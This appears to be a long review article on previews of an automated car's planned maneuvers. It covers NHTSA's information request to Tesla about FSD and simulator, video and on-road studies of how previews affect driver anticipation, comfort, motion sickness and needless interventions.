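NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter sent to Tesla on 3 December 2025, has a criterion for each of these cases. The agency considers whether indications of the system's intended responses are accurate, conspicuous and "sufficiently timely such that a driver may safely supervise" and intervene. Unlike the UN's 2024 text, the letter does not specify the timing in seconds.

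Its definition of the alleged defect covers a response by FSD that may break traffic law, and also a failure to give adequate advance indications of the intended response. Under this wording, a poor preview can itself be part of the defect.

The example of a red light shows why a fixed number would be hard to choose. A car that approaches the light at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and normally brakes at a comfortable 3 meters per second squared starts braking about 67 meters before the stop line. A driver who brakes at 7 meters per second squared needs about 29 meters to stop. A driver who suspects a problem only when the car fails to start braking therefore has 38 meters, or 1.9 seconds, to react. If the screen had shown three seconds earlier that the car's planned trajectory did not include a stop, the driver would have had 4.9 seconds.

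NHTSA found that in at least some incidents, FSD appeared to enter the intersection after coming to a complete stop. The driver may have relaxed by then, and the new plan can appear on the screen just as the car pulls away. Designers could have the stopped car show that it is about to move a second or two before it does, but this would make it slower to start at every green light.

In the letter, NHTSA asks for the data needed to tell the possible failures apart. For each alleged crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline must include what the system perceived, what it planned to do, how it indicated that plan to the driver, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated. NHTSA also asks for any recordings of the center display and for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

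With such a timeline, investigators could see whether the preview matched the plan and how many seconds the driver had to react. The agency separately asks Tesla about conflicts between the system's indications and its planned responses, so it apparently doesn't assume that the two match. Some drivers had complained about a related problem: the screen showed the wrong color for a traffic light. A driver who noticed the error would have had a reason to brake even without seeing the planned path.

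The complaints are weaker evidence. Their number had grown from 44 to 62 by December, but drivers who write to a regulator are not a random sample, and a driver who missed an indication may sincerely report that there was none. The count also doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so NHTSA asked for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged.

Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026, and the company could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer properly. The case was still open in March 2026, when Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, counted it as one of three concurrent federal investigations into FSD.

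A preliminary evaluation like this one is the first step before the agency can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an earlier investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. It moved that investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis, 17 months later. At that pace, PE25012 would reach the same stage in March 2027.

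## Do previews help people anticipate what the car will do?

Three seconds' notice of a maneuver is useful only if it helps the driver anticipate it. Researchers can test this by pausing a simulation and asking drivers what will happen next, by tracking whether they look at the right part of the road in time, or by recording whether they move a foot toward the brake before the car in front slows down. More often, researchers ask people afterwards whether the car's behavior was clear. Those answers are weaker evidence, because someone can feel well informed and still be surprised by the next lane change.

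The ideal experiment would show drivers the car's planned path on an instrument cluster and measure whether it helps them predict the next maneuver. The closest studies used windshield displays, showed something other than the planned path, or relied on questionnaires.

### What drivers want to know

At Level 2, drivers mostly expect to see what the car has detected. Ulahannan, Cain and colleagues (*User expectations of partial driving automation capabilities*, 2019) interviewed 25 people in a driving simulator with all the vehicle's own displays switched off. They paused the drive after each of five events, such as a junction or heavy traffic, and asked what information people would expect to see, where and when. People most often mentioned the car's awareness of its surroundings, including the traffic and the road ahead (174 mentions). They mentioned the state of the handover between car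 and driver 95 times.

The counts are a rough guide because one person could mention the same thing several times, and all the participants were students or staff at the University of Warwick, 22 of them under 30. Still, the car's next move does not seem to be the first thing people ask about. Some participants wanted details of the system's status and driving, while others wanted little information, which is a problem at Level 2 because drivers need those details to supervise the car.

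Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study with 39 drivers. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards on the road.

People rarely look at the cluster when the car needs no supervision. In *Information Needs and Visual Attention during Urban, Highly Automated Driving*, Feierle, Danner and colleagues (2020) took 40 people through a simulated city. Eye tracking showed that people with nothing else to do looked at the windshield 76% of the time and at the cluster 7% of the time. For people with another activity, the shares were 32% and 6%. The paper also tabulates how much people needed to know the system's status, the navigation information, the speed and the speed limit, but not the planned maneuver.

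At that rate, drivers would often miss a silent arrow on the cluster. If each glance lasts one second and glances come at regular intervals, 7% means one glance about every 14 seconds. An arrow that lights up for three seconds before a lane change would overlap with a glance about 28% of the time (4 / 14). A Level 2 driver may look more often, and a ticking turn signal would help drivers notice the arrow.

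Spoken announcements can partly replace looking at the display. *Improving Usefulness of Automated Driving by Lowering Primary Task Interference* (Naujoks, Forster and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which drivers worked on another task while the car drove. They monitored the visual display less when a voice announced upcoming maneuvers than when the car played generic sounds. This makes glances hard to interpret, because a driver who looks at the display less may have lost interest in the car's plans or may already know them.

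### A planned path in an online video

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, tested a planned path separately from other information a car can display. They filmed a drive through the busy center of Ulm, Germany, from the passenger seat and added graphics to simulate an augmented reality windshield display. The detection layer colored pedestrians, vehicles and signs. The prediction layer showed where other road users were likely to go. The maneuver layer drew the car's planned path as a row of arrows, which ranged from blue where the path was certain to pink where it was not.

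The 216 participants were all from the United States and were 26 years old on average. Each watched one of eight versions of the video, which together covered every combination of the three layers. They imagined sitting in the car and then filled in questionnaires, which included a single rating of mental load from 1 to 20. The researchers measured situation awareness with a standard questionnaire in which people judge their own understanding, and did not ask participants to predict what the car would do.

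The maneuver layer had no significant effect on mental load, overall situation awareness, or participants' ratings of whether it was always clear what the car would do next. It lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale. The prediction layer, by contrast, raised mental load from 9.9 to 12.4.

Yet people wanted to see the path. Those who had not seen it asked for more information about the car's future course than those who had. The average answer was above the middle of the scale in all eight groups.

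The path seemed to help only when the screen also showed what the car had detected. Among people who saw the path, those who also saw the detected objects reported better understanding, and their ratings of how clear the reasons for the car's behavior were followed a similar pattern. A line that swerves left is easier to understand if the screen also highlights the cyclist on the right. But the result for understanding was only just significant (p = 0.046), and with dozens of questions, a few such results would turn up by chance.

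Colley and colleagues suspect that people trusted the car too much when they saw no graphics, and that the display corrected this. The colors suggest a simpler explanation. A path that turns pink shows viewers that the car's plan is uncertain, which could lower their trust. An ordinary single-color path line might not have had this effect.

*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) tested an augmented reality windshield display in a driving simulation. The display showed what the car perceived and what it had decided. People scored higher on situation awareness with the display than without it, both on an objective measure and in their own ratings, and the improvement was larger in poor visibility. Because the display showed perception as well as decisions, the improvement may have come from the highlighted pedestrians rather than the preview.

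### Acting before the brake lights come on

Drivers' actions are the clearest sign of anticipation. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) reports on a University of Toronto simulator study of 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, and drivers could also do a word-search task on a touchscreen beside the dashboard.

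In one scenario, the car follows a line of four vehicles toward a slow tractor on a country road. The vehicles brake one after another, starting from the front, and the brake lights of the car directly ahead come on last. A driver who has been reading the traffic can slow down before then. The researchers counted this as early action, and they counted only moving a hand or foot toward the controls as preparation. Raters judged the videos, and the researchers discarded movements by drivers who had not looked at any of the cues in the traffic.

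Each driver used one of three displays, all on the windshield. The baseline showed only whether the automation was on. The second display drew up to four bars across the road to show how hard the car ahead could brake before the automation would fail to stop in time. If the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to stop in time, the bars turned red, and the car requested a takeover with a brake symbol and beeps. The third display had all this plus a small map of the surrounding traffic in the bottom right corner.

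| Compared with the baseline | Takeover requests and capability | The same, plus traffic map |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating (action or preparation) | 3.8 times lower | 2.6 times higher |
| Time spent looking at cues in the traffic | Less | No significant difference |
| Smallest gap to the other car when the driver had to act | Longer | Longest |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.6 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

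If drivers anticipated 30% of the events with the baseline display, for example, these odds would mean they anticipated about 10% with the second display and 53% with the third.

The 16 drivers with the second display did not act early in any of their 128 scenarios. Some prepared, so they had probably noticed the conflict, but they waited for the car to request a takeover. The display still left them safer than the baseline when they had to act, because the request worked every time. In a silent failure, the car would not have made a request.

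The map mainly helped drivers prepare, so its benefit is narrower than the odds suggest. For early action alone, drivers with the map did not differ significantly from the baseline group. They also did not spend significantly more time looking at the cues, which suggests that the map helped them interpret what they saw. The study may overstate how much a map would help in a real car. To reduce clutter, its map showed only the vehicles relevant to the coming conflict, and a real car would have to work out which ones those are.

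Drivers found the automation more satisfying with the second display than with the map, although they anticipated least with the second display. A carmaker that chose between the two by questionnaire would probably pick the wrong one and leave out the map.

### What this implies for a path line without traffic

None of the Toronto displays showed the car's planned path. The map included potential paths of vehicles to show how the traffic might develop, but it did not show the automation's next maneuver. The study is therefore indirect evidence about previews.

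Like the second display, a path line on an otherwise empty screen gives information about the automation but leaves out the traffic. If drivers react to it in the same way, they will watch the road less and leave more to the car. The comparison is loose, however, because drivers who expect a takeover request have a reason to wait for it, while a path line gives drivers no reason to expect a warning.

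Other evidence suggests that a plan needs context. Koo and colleagues compared messages about how a car was acting with messages about why. According to Colley and colleagues' summary, the "how" messages could overload drivers, the "why" messages led to the highest trust, and both together led to the safest driving. A lane-change arrow alone is a "how" message, and drawing a truck in front of the car adds the "why".

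Drivers can also anticipate a slowdown earlier from the traffic than from the car's plan. In the tractor scenario, the first cue was visible for an average of 37 seconds before the brake lights of the car ahead came on, compared with about 10 to 13 seconds in the other three scenarios. Adaptive cruise control that responds only to the vehicle directly ahead would plan to hold its speed for nearly all of those intervals, so a preview of its plan would show nothing unusual.

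A planner that accounts for more of the traffic could start slowing earlier, and its preview would be more useful. But NVIDIA's network plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so for most of those 37 seconds a driver would learn more by looking past the next car at the tractor.

### Passengers on real roads

In *What and When to Explain*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested displays in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add the graphics. Participants rode as passengers, as they would in a car that needs no driver. The researchers compared graphics of what the car perceived, graphics of what it was paying attention to, and both together. Some passengers saw the graphics all the time, and others saw them only in risky situations.

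Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental burden, even though the display did not explain the car's actions. The study supports drawing the detected traffic, as many cars already do, but because the graphics did not include the planned maneuver, it does not show whether adding a path line would help.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed by information. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) had people rate how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 video clips of driving. According to *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 study found that people mainly want explanations at critical moments, such as near-collisions.

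A display that appears only when the car detects a risk would stay dark if the sensors missed a broken-down van ahead. Passengers can accept this because they are not supposed to intervene, but a Level 2 driver, who has to supervise the car, could take the dark screen as a sign that there is no danger.

### How many seconds ahead?

The announcement should come before the maneuver. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that Haspiel and colleagues found drivers preferred getting an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. This finding only concerns preference, and "just before" doesn't specify a lead time. Bairy and colleagues state that the best lead time is still unclear.

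One experiment gives a rough lower limit on how long people need to act on an on-screen cue. Seventeen people played a laptop game in which a word such as "red" appeared at the top of the screen, and they had to move a figure between three lanes to collect coins of that color. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act. The researchers had predicted about 3 seconds from a model of attention, and they regard the result as confirmation.

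Three seconds is probably too short for a driver. The 2.58 seconds is an average, so many responses took longer. The players were also already looking at the screen, and the word was an instruction. A driver has to notice the arrow, work out what the car will do, check the mirror and decide whether to act. However, the game may have inflated the times, because players might have had to wait for a coin of the right color.

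If the three seconds end when the tire crosses the lane marking, as in the earlier example, the car would already be moving sideways before the average player reacted.

Very early notice has a different problem: the driver's mirror check goes out of date before the maneuver begins. Suppose a car in the left lane is approaching from behind, traveling 10 meters per second faster than the driver's car. If the announcement comes ten seconds before the lane change and the driver checks the mirror right away, a car 100 meters back will be alongside when the maneuver begins. With three seconds' notice, a car that will end up alongside is only 30 meters back when the driver checks, so it is much harder to overlook.

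An early announcement may also come before the driver can see its cause. A braking sign that lights up ten seconds before the car slows for a queue around a bend could look like a false alarm. If the queue then clears and the car never brakes, the driver has a reason to ignore the next sign. None of the studies above varied how many seconds before a lane change or braking maneuver the announcement appeared, so they do not show how early is too early. A sensible compromise would be to display the intention early and add a second signal, such as the turn-signal sound, a few seconds before the car moves. The driver could then look for the reason first and check the mirror just before the maneuver.

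Late messages can still be useful for other purposes. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode as passengers in a virtual reality simulation of a self-driving car. In one version, a voice explained every event as it began. In the other, the researchers had decided in advance which messages to play at once, delay by 20 seconds or leave out, based on the event's importance and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less interrupting, and trusted the two versions about equally.

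Bairy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an explanation given 14 seconds after a takeover request improved situation awareness. Such messages help people understand what has just happened, but a driver who may have to stop a lane change needs the information before the car leaves its lane.

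## Do previews make the ride more comfortable?

A preview can make the ride more comfortable even if nobody acts on it. A passenger who knows that the car is about to brake may be less frightened when it does, and less likely to feel sick. Comfort here means feeling safe, being free of stress and not getting motion sick. A preview could improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a screen that reassures passengers also makes them look down, and people in moving cars tend to feel sicker when they can't see the road.

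### Passengers with nothing else to do

One simulator experiment measured discomfort throughout the ride. Fifty people aged 20 to 38, none of whom had ridden in a highly automated car, sat in the passenger seat while the car drove itself through a town and along a country road for 7 kilometers. They pressed a handheld lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt.

Each participant took the same ride three times, with different content on a head-down display in the center of the dashboard. On one ride, the display showed only the speed. On another, it showed the detected traffic, the traffic lights and the next maneuver with a countdown throughout. On the remaining ride, a situation-dependent version added this information 10 seconds before each of nine complex situations, such as an intersection, and removed it once the car had passed, so the full display was on for about 26% of that ride.

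Both versions reduced discomfort by about the same amount compared with the speedometer. In the lever readings, discomfort peaked at intersections and wherever the car had to deal with other road users. On the stretches in between, people felt almost no discomfort with any display, which may be why the permanent version had no advantage.

In questionnaires after each ride, people also rated the rides with either version as safer and more enjoyable, and the car's behavior as much easier to understand. Those who trusted automated cars more from the start felt safest with the situation-dependent version, while the more skeptical half tended to prefer constant information. A menu setting could serve both groups. But the lever readings showed no such difference between the groups, so the difference may reflect how people judge a ride afterwards more than how they feel during it.

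The display showed both the next maneuver and the detected traffic, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The baseline was also weaker than the screens in many cars, which already show surrounding traffic. Adding a maneuver preview to one of those screens would probably reduce discomfort by less than this experiment suggests.

### Adding a sound

The passengers in that simulator had little to do except watch, whereas drivers at Level 3 may be busy with something else. In the Delft experiment with the center-console tablet, Kim and colleagues had 27 participants type on a second tablet in their laps while the car drove.

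They tried four versions for about seven minutes each. One was a baseline without maneuver information. The other three showed a picture and text for each maneuver, either silently, with a one-second beep, or with "spatial" sounds that moved through the cabin. For instance, a sound came from the front left speaker before the car moved left to overtake.

| Compared with the baseline | Picture only | Picture and beep | Picture and spatial sound |
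|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No clear improvement | Higher | Higher |
| Acceptance | Higher | Higher, also than with picture only | Higher |
| Stress caused by the situation | No clear improvement | Lower, also than with picture only | Lower |
| Sense of control | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| People who called the sound annoying | Not applicable | 1 of 27 | 15 of 27 |

The beep was the same for every maneuver, so drivers could tell from it only that one was coming. It didn't measurably increase the time they spent looking up. The 18 people with usable eye-tracking data looked at the road about 5% of the time and at the display about 4%, with no significant difference between versions. The beep may have worked by getting drivers to look at the screen when it showed a maneuver, since at a random moment it usually shows none.

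After each maneuver, participants answered questions about what was happening and what the car would do, and their answers fit this explanation. They did better with either sound than with the picture alone in every maneuver except the roundabout. The questions may have exaggerated the benefit, though, because people who expect to be questioned have a reason to pay attention that a Level 3 driver normally lacks.

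Many participants found the spatial sounds too long or unclear. For one overtaking maneuver, the sounds for moving out, moving back and settling into the lane together lasted at least 16.5 seconds. Over 20 such maneuvers, the driver would hear at least five and a half minutes of sound, compared with 20 seconds if each maneuver had a single beep.

### Announcing the merge or the maneuver?

In a second Delft experiment, reported in *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2024), 22 people had to supervise a simulated Level 2 car at 100 km/h with their hands on the wheel. Other cars merged into their lane from on-ramps, and the automation either braked or changed lanes. The experiment compared a baseline without a display with four versions of a display on a 10-inch tablet on the center console. All four showed the traffic from above and a message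 when the car detected a merging vehicle, and two added a message about the maneuver. The messages were either silent or came with a voice, which said, for example, "we are slowing down".

Drivers trusted the car most when the display and the voice announced both the merging vehicle and the maneuver. They trusted it significantly more than when a voice announced only the merging vehicle, so the voice alone does not explain the benefit. Announcing the maneuver in text without sound did not significantly increase trust or acceptance compared with having no display.

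Kim and colleagues suspect that drivers looked at the tablet when it reported the merging vehicle, then looked up to find that vehicle on the road and missed the maneuver message that followed. If so, the silent preview failed because drivers were watching the road, as they should at Level 2. When the researchers asked how people would like to learn about maneuvers, nine chose sound only, ten chose sound and picture, and three chose picture only.

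The displays had less effect on how safe people felt. Their effect on perceived risk just missed statistical significance (p = 0.050). The distance at which the other car merged had a far larger effect on perceived risk (effect size 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the choice of display (0.11).

Drivers felt least safe when a car merged 5 meters ahead and the automation braked at 8 meters per second squared. At that rate, slowing from 100 to 60 km/h takes 1.4 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds at a gentle 2 meters per second squared. Participants pressed the brake only in these events, and about equally often with every version. Carmakers could probably do more to make people feel safe by having the car brake earlier than by adding a preview.

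### An empty driver's seat

*Conveying Automated Vehicle 'Intentions'* (Miller, Basantis and Doerzaph, 2019) describes a Virginia Tech test of previews in a real car with nobody in the driver's seat. A safety driver sat in the front passenger seat and pretended to be another participant. The four conditions were no information, a visual display with a 3D model of the surroundings, sounds, and the display and sounds together. The researchers used other vehicles, actors and inflatable targets to make the traffic more complicated, and asked participants after each scenario how much trust, safety and comfort they felt.

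In a study published by Basantis and colleagues in 2021, as described by Kim and colleagues, people in the rear seat reported more trust and felt safer when a sound announced the maneuvers than when they had only a visual display of the car's path. The Level 3 paper by Kim and colleagues also reports that the sounds were less effective at drawing people's attention to details of their surroundings. That hardly matters to a passenger, but a supervising driver who relaxes on hearing "turning left" still has to look for pedestrians on that side.

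The comparison with no information needs some care because participants started with a ride that had no display or obstacles, and the more complicated scenarios came afterwards. People may become more comfortable because the car has already driven them safely once, or less comfortable because the later rides are harder. Comparing the sound with the picture avoids most of this problem.

Pictures did better in a study by Oliveira and colleagues, who took 25 people around an indoor arena in a driverless pod and compared several screens. *Rearward Seating Orientation Decreases Trust and Increases Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rottmann, Waldmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a camera picture with the pod's future path and possible hazards drawn over it increased trust and made the system more transparent. It also notes that the passengers had no other task, which could explain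 why a picture was enough in the arena but not in Delft, where the drivers were typing or watching the traffic.

### Stress in a 15-second video

The largest of the comfort studies, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), was an online experiment with 394 people in Australia. Participants watched six clips of automated driving, each 10 to 15 seconds long, and monitored the car as if they might have to take over. The clips showed either no added graphics, a forecast of the car's planned path, or that path plus transparent blue squares around road users that might become involved in a crash.

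People reported less stress when they saw the path. They also found it useful and were more willing to use an automated car in future. Adding the squares raised the usefulness and willingness ratings further. The experiment also measured trust and situation awareness, but its summary of the benefits doesn't mention them.

The condition without graphics strengthens the study because it shows that the path was better than no graphics, not just better than another design. In the German video experiment described earlier, the planned path lowered trust, possibly because its colors showed uncertainty. The two online experiments therefore offer little evidence that drawing a path makes people trust the car more, although it may calm them.

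The stress was mild, however, because each participant watched at most 90 seconds of driving on video and was in no danger. A path line may well calm someone watching a clip, but a person in a car that is braking hard behind a truck also feels the braking and could be hurt.

### Why foreseeing a turn should prevent nausea

Motion sickness is a good test for previews because a theory explains why they should work. *Efficacy of augmented visual environments for reducing sickness in autonomous vehicles* (de Winkel, Pretto and colleagues, 2021) calls sensory conflict theory arguably the most influential explanation of motion sickness. According to the theory, people get sick when their senses disagree with each other or with the motion they expect.

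A driver who steers left expects the car to turn left, and then senses the turn through the balance organs in the inner ear. A passenger who is reading senses the same turn without expecting it, while looking at a page that isn't moving. A preview doesn't change the motion the passenger feels, but it could help them expect it.

Older experiments support parts of this account. Rolnick and Lubow exposed pairs of people to the same motion and gave one person in each pair control over it. The person without control got sicker. Griffin and Newman found that passengers with a clear view of the road ahead got less sick than those without one. Drivers lose control of the motion when the car is automated, and they also lose the view if they use the time to read.

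The theory also implies limits on what a preview can do. It can show only motion that the car has already planned, such as leaving the motorway in five seconds. If a child runs out from between parked cars, the car brakes as soon as it can, which leaves no time for a useful warning to the passenger. Kuiper, Bos and Diels compared screens at different heights in a car and found less sickness when passengers could still see outside out of the corner of their eye. A preview that people have to look down at could therefore cause some of the sickness it is meant to prevent.

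### Visual cues against motion sickness

De Winkel and colleagues summarize an experiment by Karjanto and colleagues in which lights blinked on the left or right of a central screen, starting three seconds before the car turned in that direction. Passengers who saw the lights got less sick than those who had no visual information about the car's motion.

The team's own experiment found no benefit. Nineteen people who said they were prone to motion sickness sat in a moving simulator. They wore a headset that showed the inside of a car in which they were riding backward, and they played Pong on a virtual tablet. In two of the three rides, dots streamed across panels on the doors, on the floor and between the seats, turning green when the car accelerated and red when it braked. The dots showed the car's current motion in one ride and its motion half a second ahead in the other. Sickness was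 about the same in all three rides.

De Winkel and colleagues suggest that the view through the windows, which everyone had, already provided most of the possible benefit. The short lead time may be another reason. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 meters in half a second, compared with 42 meters in the three seconds that Karjanto's lights allowed. The researchers had tried longer intervals on themselves, but the dots then seemed unrelated to the car's movement. An arrow doesn't have this problem, because people don't expect it to move in step with the car.

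The sample was also small for a test of sickness. Seven of the 19 participants either turned out not to be especially susceptible or did not get sick. Excluding them did not change the conclusion but left only 12 people.

### Arrows that passengers hardly looked at

Rottmann and colleagues tested arrows on screens in a moving van on a German test track. A robot operated the steering wheel and pedals, and 46 people completed six rides of five and a half minutes each, three facing forward and three facing backward. The 13-inch screens between the seats were off, showed the view through the windshield, or showed that view with arrows and symbols for the next maneuver. Some participants also saw boxes around detected road users. During the rides, participants played Categories, a word game in which players write down a city, a country and other things starting with a given letter.

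The screens had no significant effect on trust or motion sickness. They didn't even improve passengers' ratings of how well they could anticipate the van's maneuvers. Passengers looked at the screens for an average of 12 seconds per ride, or 3.6% of the time. Rottmann and colleagues conclude that displays that depend on people's attention "appear to be ineffective" when people are doing something else.

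This is good evidence that busy passengers ignore arrows, but poor evidence about whether foreseeing a maneuver prevents nausea, because the arrows did not help people foresee anything. Average sickness was also low to begin with, at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 20 when facing forward and 2.0 when facing backward, so even an effective display could not have reduced it by much. The analysis excluded another five people who had the most to gain, because they had dropped out with severe symptoms.

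### Lights in the corner of the eye

If passengers won't look at a screen, designers can try to reach them through peripheral vision. *Visualizing Driving Maneuvers Through Peripheral Displays* (2025) reports an experiment by researchers from Lippstadt and Braunschweig, who built a stationary metal cage with the interior dimensions of a Volkswagen van. They compared three displays: LED panels on the sides, ceiling and floor; LED strips below the side windows; and a conventional 13-inch screen showing a windshield video and arrows.

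The 34 participants moved a joystick to match the speed and steering that the display showed. On some runs they also solved arithmetic problems on a tablet in front of them. Before using any display, they did one run with only the arithmetic.

| Display | Correct answers in 5.5 minutes | Average joystick error (0 is perfect, 2.8 the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | Not applicable |
| LED panels | 144 | 0.32 |
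| LED strips | 141 | 0.30 |
| Conventional screen | 120 | 0.36 |

People gave a quarter fewer correct arithmetic answers with the screen, 10% fewer with the panels and 12% fewer with the strips. They also followed the car's motion more accurately with the lights than with the screen, and facing backward made no significant difference. Part of the drop in correct answers with all three displays probably came from having to move the joystick, whereas a passenger in a real car would only have to notice the lights.

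The experiment tested whether people could perceive the maneuvers, not whether they felt comfortable. The cage did not move. The displays showed the imaginary van's current maneuver rather than its next one, so they were not previews.

Using the lights as a preview could even make passengers sicker. LED panels work by imitating the scenery that streams past a window. If they show a left turn two seconds early, the cabin seems to turn while the car is still going straight, which is the kind of conflict between the senses that causes sickness. The researchers raise this risk themselves. A brief flash on the left side would announce the turn without this risk because it doesn't imitate the car's motion.

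### Vibrations and sounds against nausea

The most encouraging result on motion sickness comes from vibrations rather than visual cues. In *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road*, passengers rode around a test track while the car changed lanes, accelerated and braked. Vibrations that signaled these movements in advance reduced their symptoms by 40%, more than in earlier laboratory tests on a sled that moved back and forth in a straight line. Sounds were less effective.

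*Knowing what's coming* found that sounds announcing the next movement can also reduce motion sickness. It suggests that visual cues may be less practical in automated cars, because people will want to work on a screen during the ride. They can still notice vibrations and sounds while doing so, and the car can time both using the planned trajectory it would use to draw a path line.

For a passenger who is reading, it therefore seems better to use that trajectory to vibrate the seat than to draw a line on the center screen. The line could still help someone who is watching the display and, unlike a simple vibration, it can show which way the car will go and how far.

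### Comfort in a car that makes no mistakes

Comfort may change with experience, and these experiments were short. Participants in the Delft experiments spent roughly half an hour (Level 3) and 50 minutes (Level 2) in the simulated car across all the versions. A first-time passenger's reasons to be nervous may disappear after a week, with or without a preview. A beep that only one person in 27 found annoying in a seven-minute drive may bother many more people on a daily commute.

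Questionnaires are also imprecise. In the Level 3 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated the baseline as more demanding on their hearing than the silent picture, even though they heard only the car's ordinary noise in both. People who try several versions in a row can also easily guess which one the researchers consider the most advanced. When Kim and colleagues gave each participant only one version in a preliminary Level 2 experiment, all four displays did better than no display, but the differences between the four were not significant.

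Nearly all of these cars also drove without errors. The Delft researchers staged no failures, and the ride with the discomfort lever was a recording of faultless driving, so people who trusted the car more because of the display were right to. The Virginia Tech team planned a failure for the final ride, in which the car did not detect an inflatable pedestrian and hit it. One of their questions was whether information makes people better at judging a risky situation or too reliant on the system.

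Higher trust is a benefit only when the system is reliable enough to justify it. If a preview calms a Level 2 driver whose car is heading for a van it hasn't detected, the preview removes the unease that might have made the driver brake. Comfort ratings from rides without system errors can't show whether this happens.

Researchers could use the discomfort lever to test whether a preview helps people notice a mistake sooner. They could repeat the ride with one wrong maneuver, such as a path line that runs straight on where the car should stop, and see whether people press the lever earlier with the preview than without it. A good preview would raise discomfort at the wrong maneuver and lower it during the rest of the ride.

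## Do previews stop drivers from intervening when the car is right?

A driver who distrusts a safe maneuver and intervenes can make it dangerous. Suppose an automated car is passing a truck on a country road. The car is going 100 km/h, the truck is going 60 km/h, and the car needs to gain another 25 meters before it can pull back in, which takes 2.25 seconds. If the driver panics and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the car slows to the truck's speed in 2.2 seconds and gains only 12 meters. It must then drop back or speed up again before it can leave the oncoming lane.

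Drivers who intervene also never find out that the car would have handled the situation. Someone who always brakes for red lights before the car does never sees the car stop for one, and may eventually leave the automation off.

At Level 2, however, an intervention can be unneeded and still be the right decision. Whether it was needed depends on what the car was going to do, which the driver may have had no way of knowing. For example, a supervising driver who can't tell whether the oncoming lane is clear should brake.

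### Overtaking in fog

In *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts*, Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann of Ulm University in Germany used fog to create this kind of conflict. They put 29 people in a fixed-base simulator of a car whose radar worked in fog. A 17-inch touchscreen on the center console highlighted the planned maneuver, such as overtaking or following the car in front. Drivers canceled 2% of the overtakes in clear weather and 83% when they could see only 50 meters.

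The screen showed the plan in both cases, so knowing the plan was not enough to reassure the drivers. Their caution was reasonable, because with the other traffic driving at 60 km/h, an oncoming car would have come out of the fog about 1.1 seconds before a head-on collision.

The 83% is probably higher than it would be in everyday driving. The researchers told participants to question the car's decisions, and during the practice drive the car braked hard and abandoned an overtake because of a radar shortcoming. Participants' acceptance of automated cars fell from 5.03 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale over the session. This fits the worry that such conflicts put people off, but the study had no comparison group that drove without conflicts.

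Drivers also canceled 95% of the maneuvers in which the car stayed behind slower traffic in clear weather. A preview can do little to prevent these cancellations, because the drivers presumably understood the plan and didn't like it.

### Information that drivers can check

In the follow-up experiment, *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior in Automated Vehicles*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested whether more information would help. Each of the 28 participants rode through four overtakes in fog, with 50 meters of visibility, and the car was right to overtake each time. The center-console screen again showed everyone the planned maneuver. For half of them, it also showed a bird's-eye view of the road and the detected traffic, including vehicles hidden in the fog. Half the drivers in each condition met oncoming traffic and half did not, which made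 four groups of seven.

Oncoming traffic let drivers check the bird's-eye view against the road. They could watch an icon approach on the screen and then see a real car come out of the fog at the expected moment. Without oncoming traffic, the screen showed an empty lane, and drivers couldn't tell through the fog whether the road was clear or the radar had missed something.

Participants could reject an overtake by holding down the brake, after which the car dropped back and followed the slower vehicle by itself. Those who had the bird's-eye view and met oncoming traffic rejected 5 of 28 overtakes (18%). The other three groups had only the view, only the oncoming traffic, or neither. Together they rejected 57 of 84 overtakes (68%), with no significant differences between the groups.

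The statistical evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Woide and colleagues report a chi-square value of 21.53 (p < 0.001). Rejections of 5, 18, 19 and 20 out of 28 give exactly this value if all 112 overtakes are treated as independent observations. But they weren't independent, because each driver contributed four overtakes, and a driver who rejects the first is likely to reject the next.

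The researchers' other test, a logistic model that allows for differences between drivers, is a better guide. In this model, the extra effect of combining view and traffic is also significant, but only just (p = 0.040), and the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 14% reduction in the odds of rejection, approximately, to one of over 99%. With seven people per group, a couple of unusually trusting drivers could account for much of the difference.

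Information that drivers couldn't check may even have done harm. When there was no oncoming traffic, people with the bird's-eye view trusted the car less and felt more in conflict with it than people without it. One possible reason is that the view reminded them of oncoming cars without giving them evidence that the radar could detect them.

Woide and colleagues recommend showing the bird's-eye view all the time, so that drivers can compare it with real traffic before they need it. That reasoning counts against the situation-dependent display from the discomfort-lever experiment, because a display that appears only before difficult maneuvers gives drivers little chance to check it under easy conditions. In that experiment, the situation-dependent display calmed passengers about as well as the permanent one.

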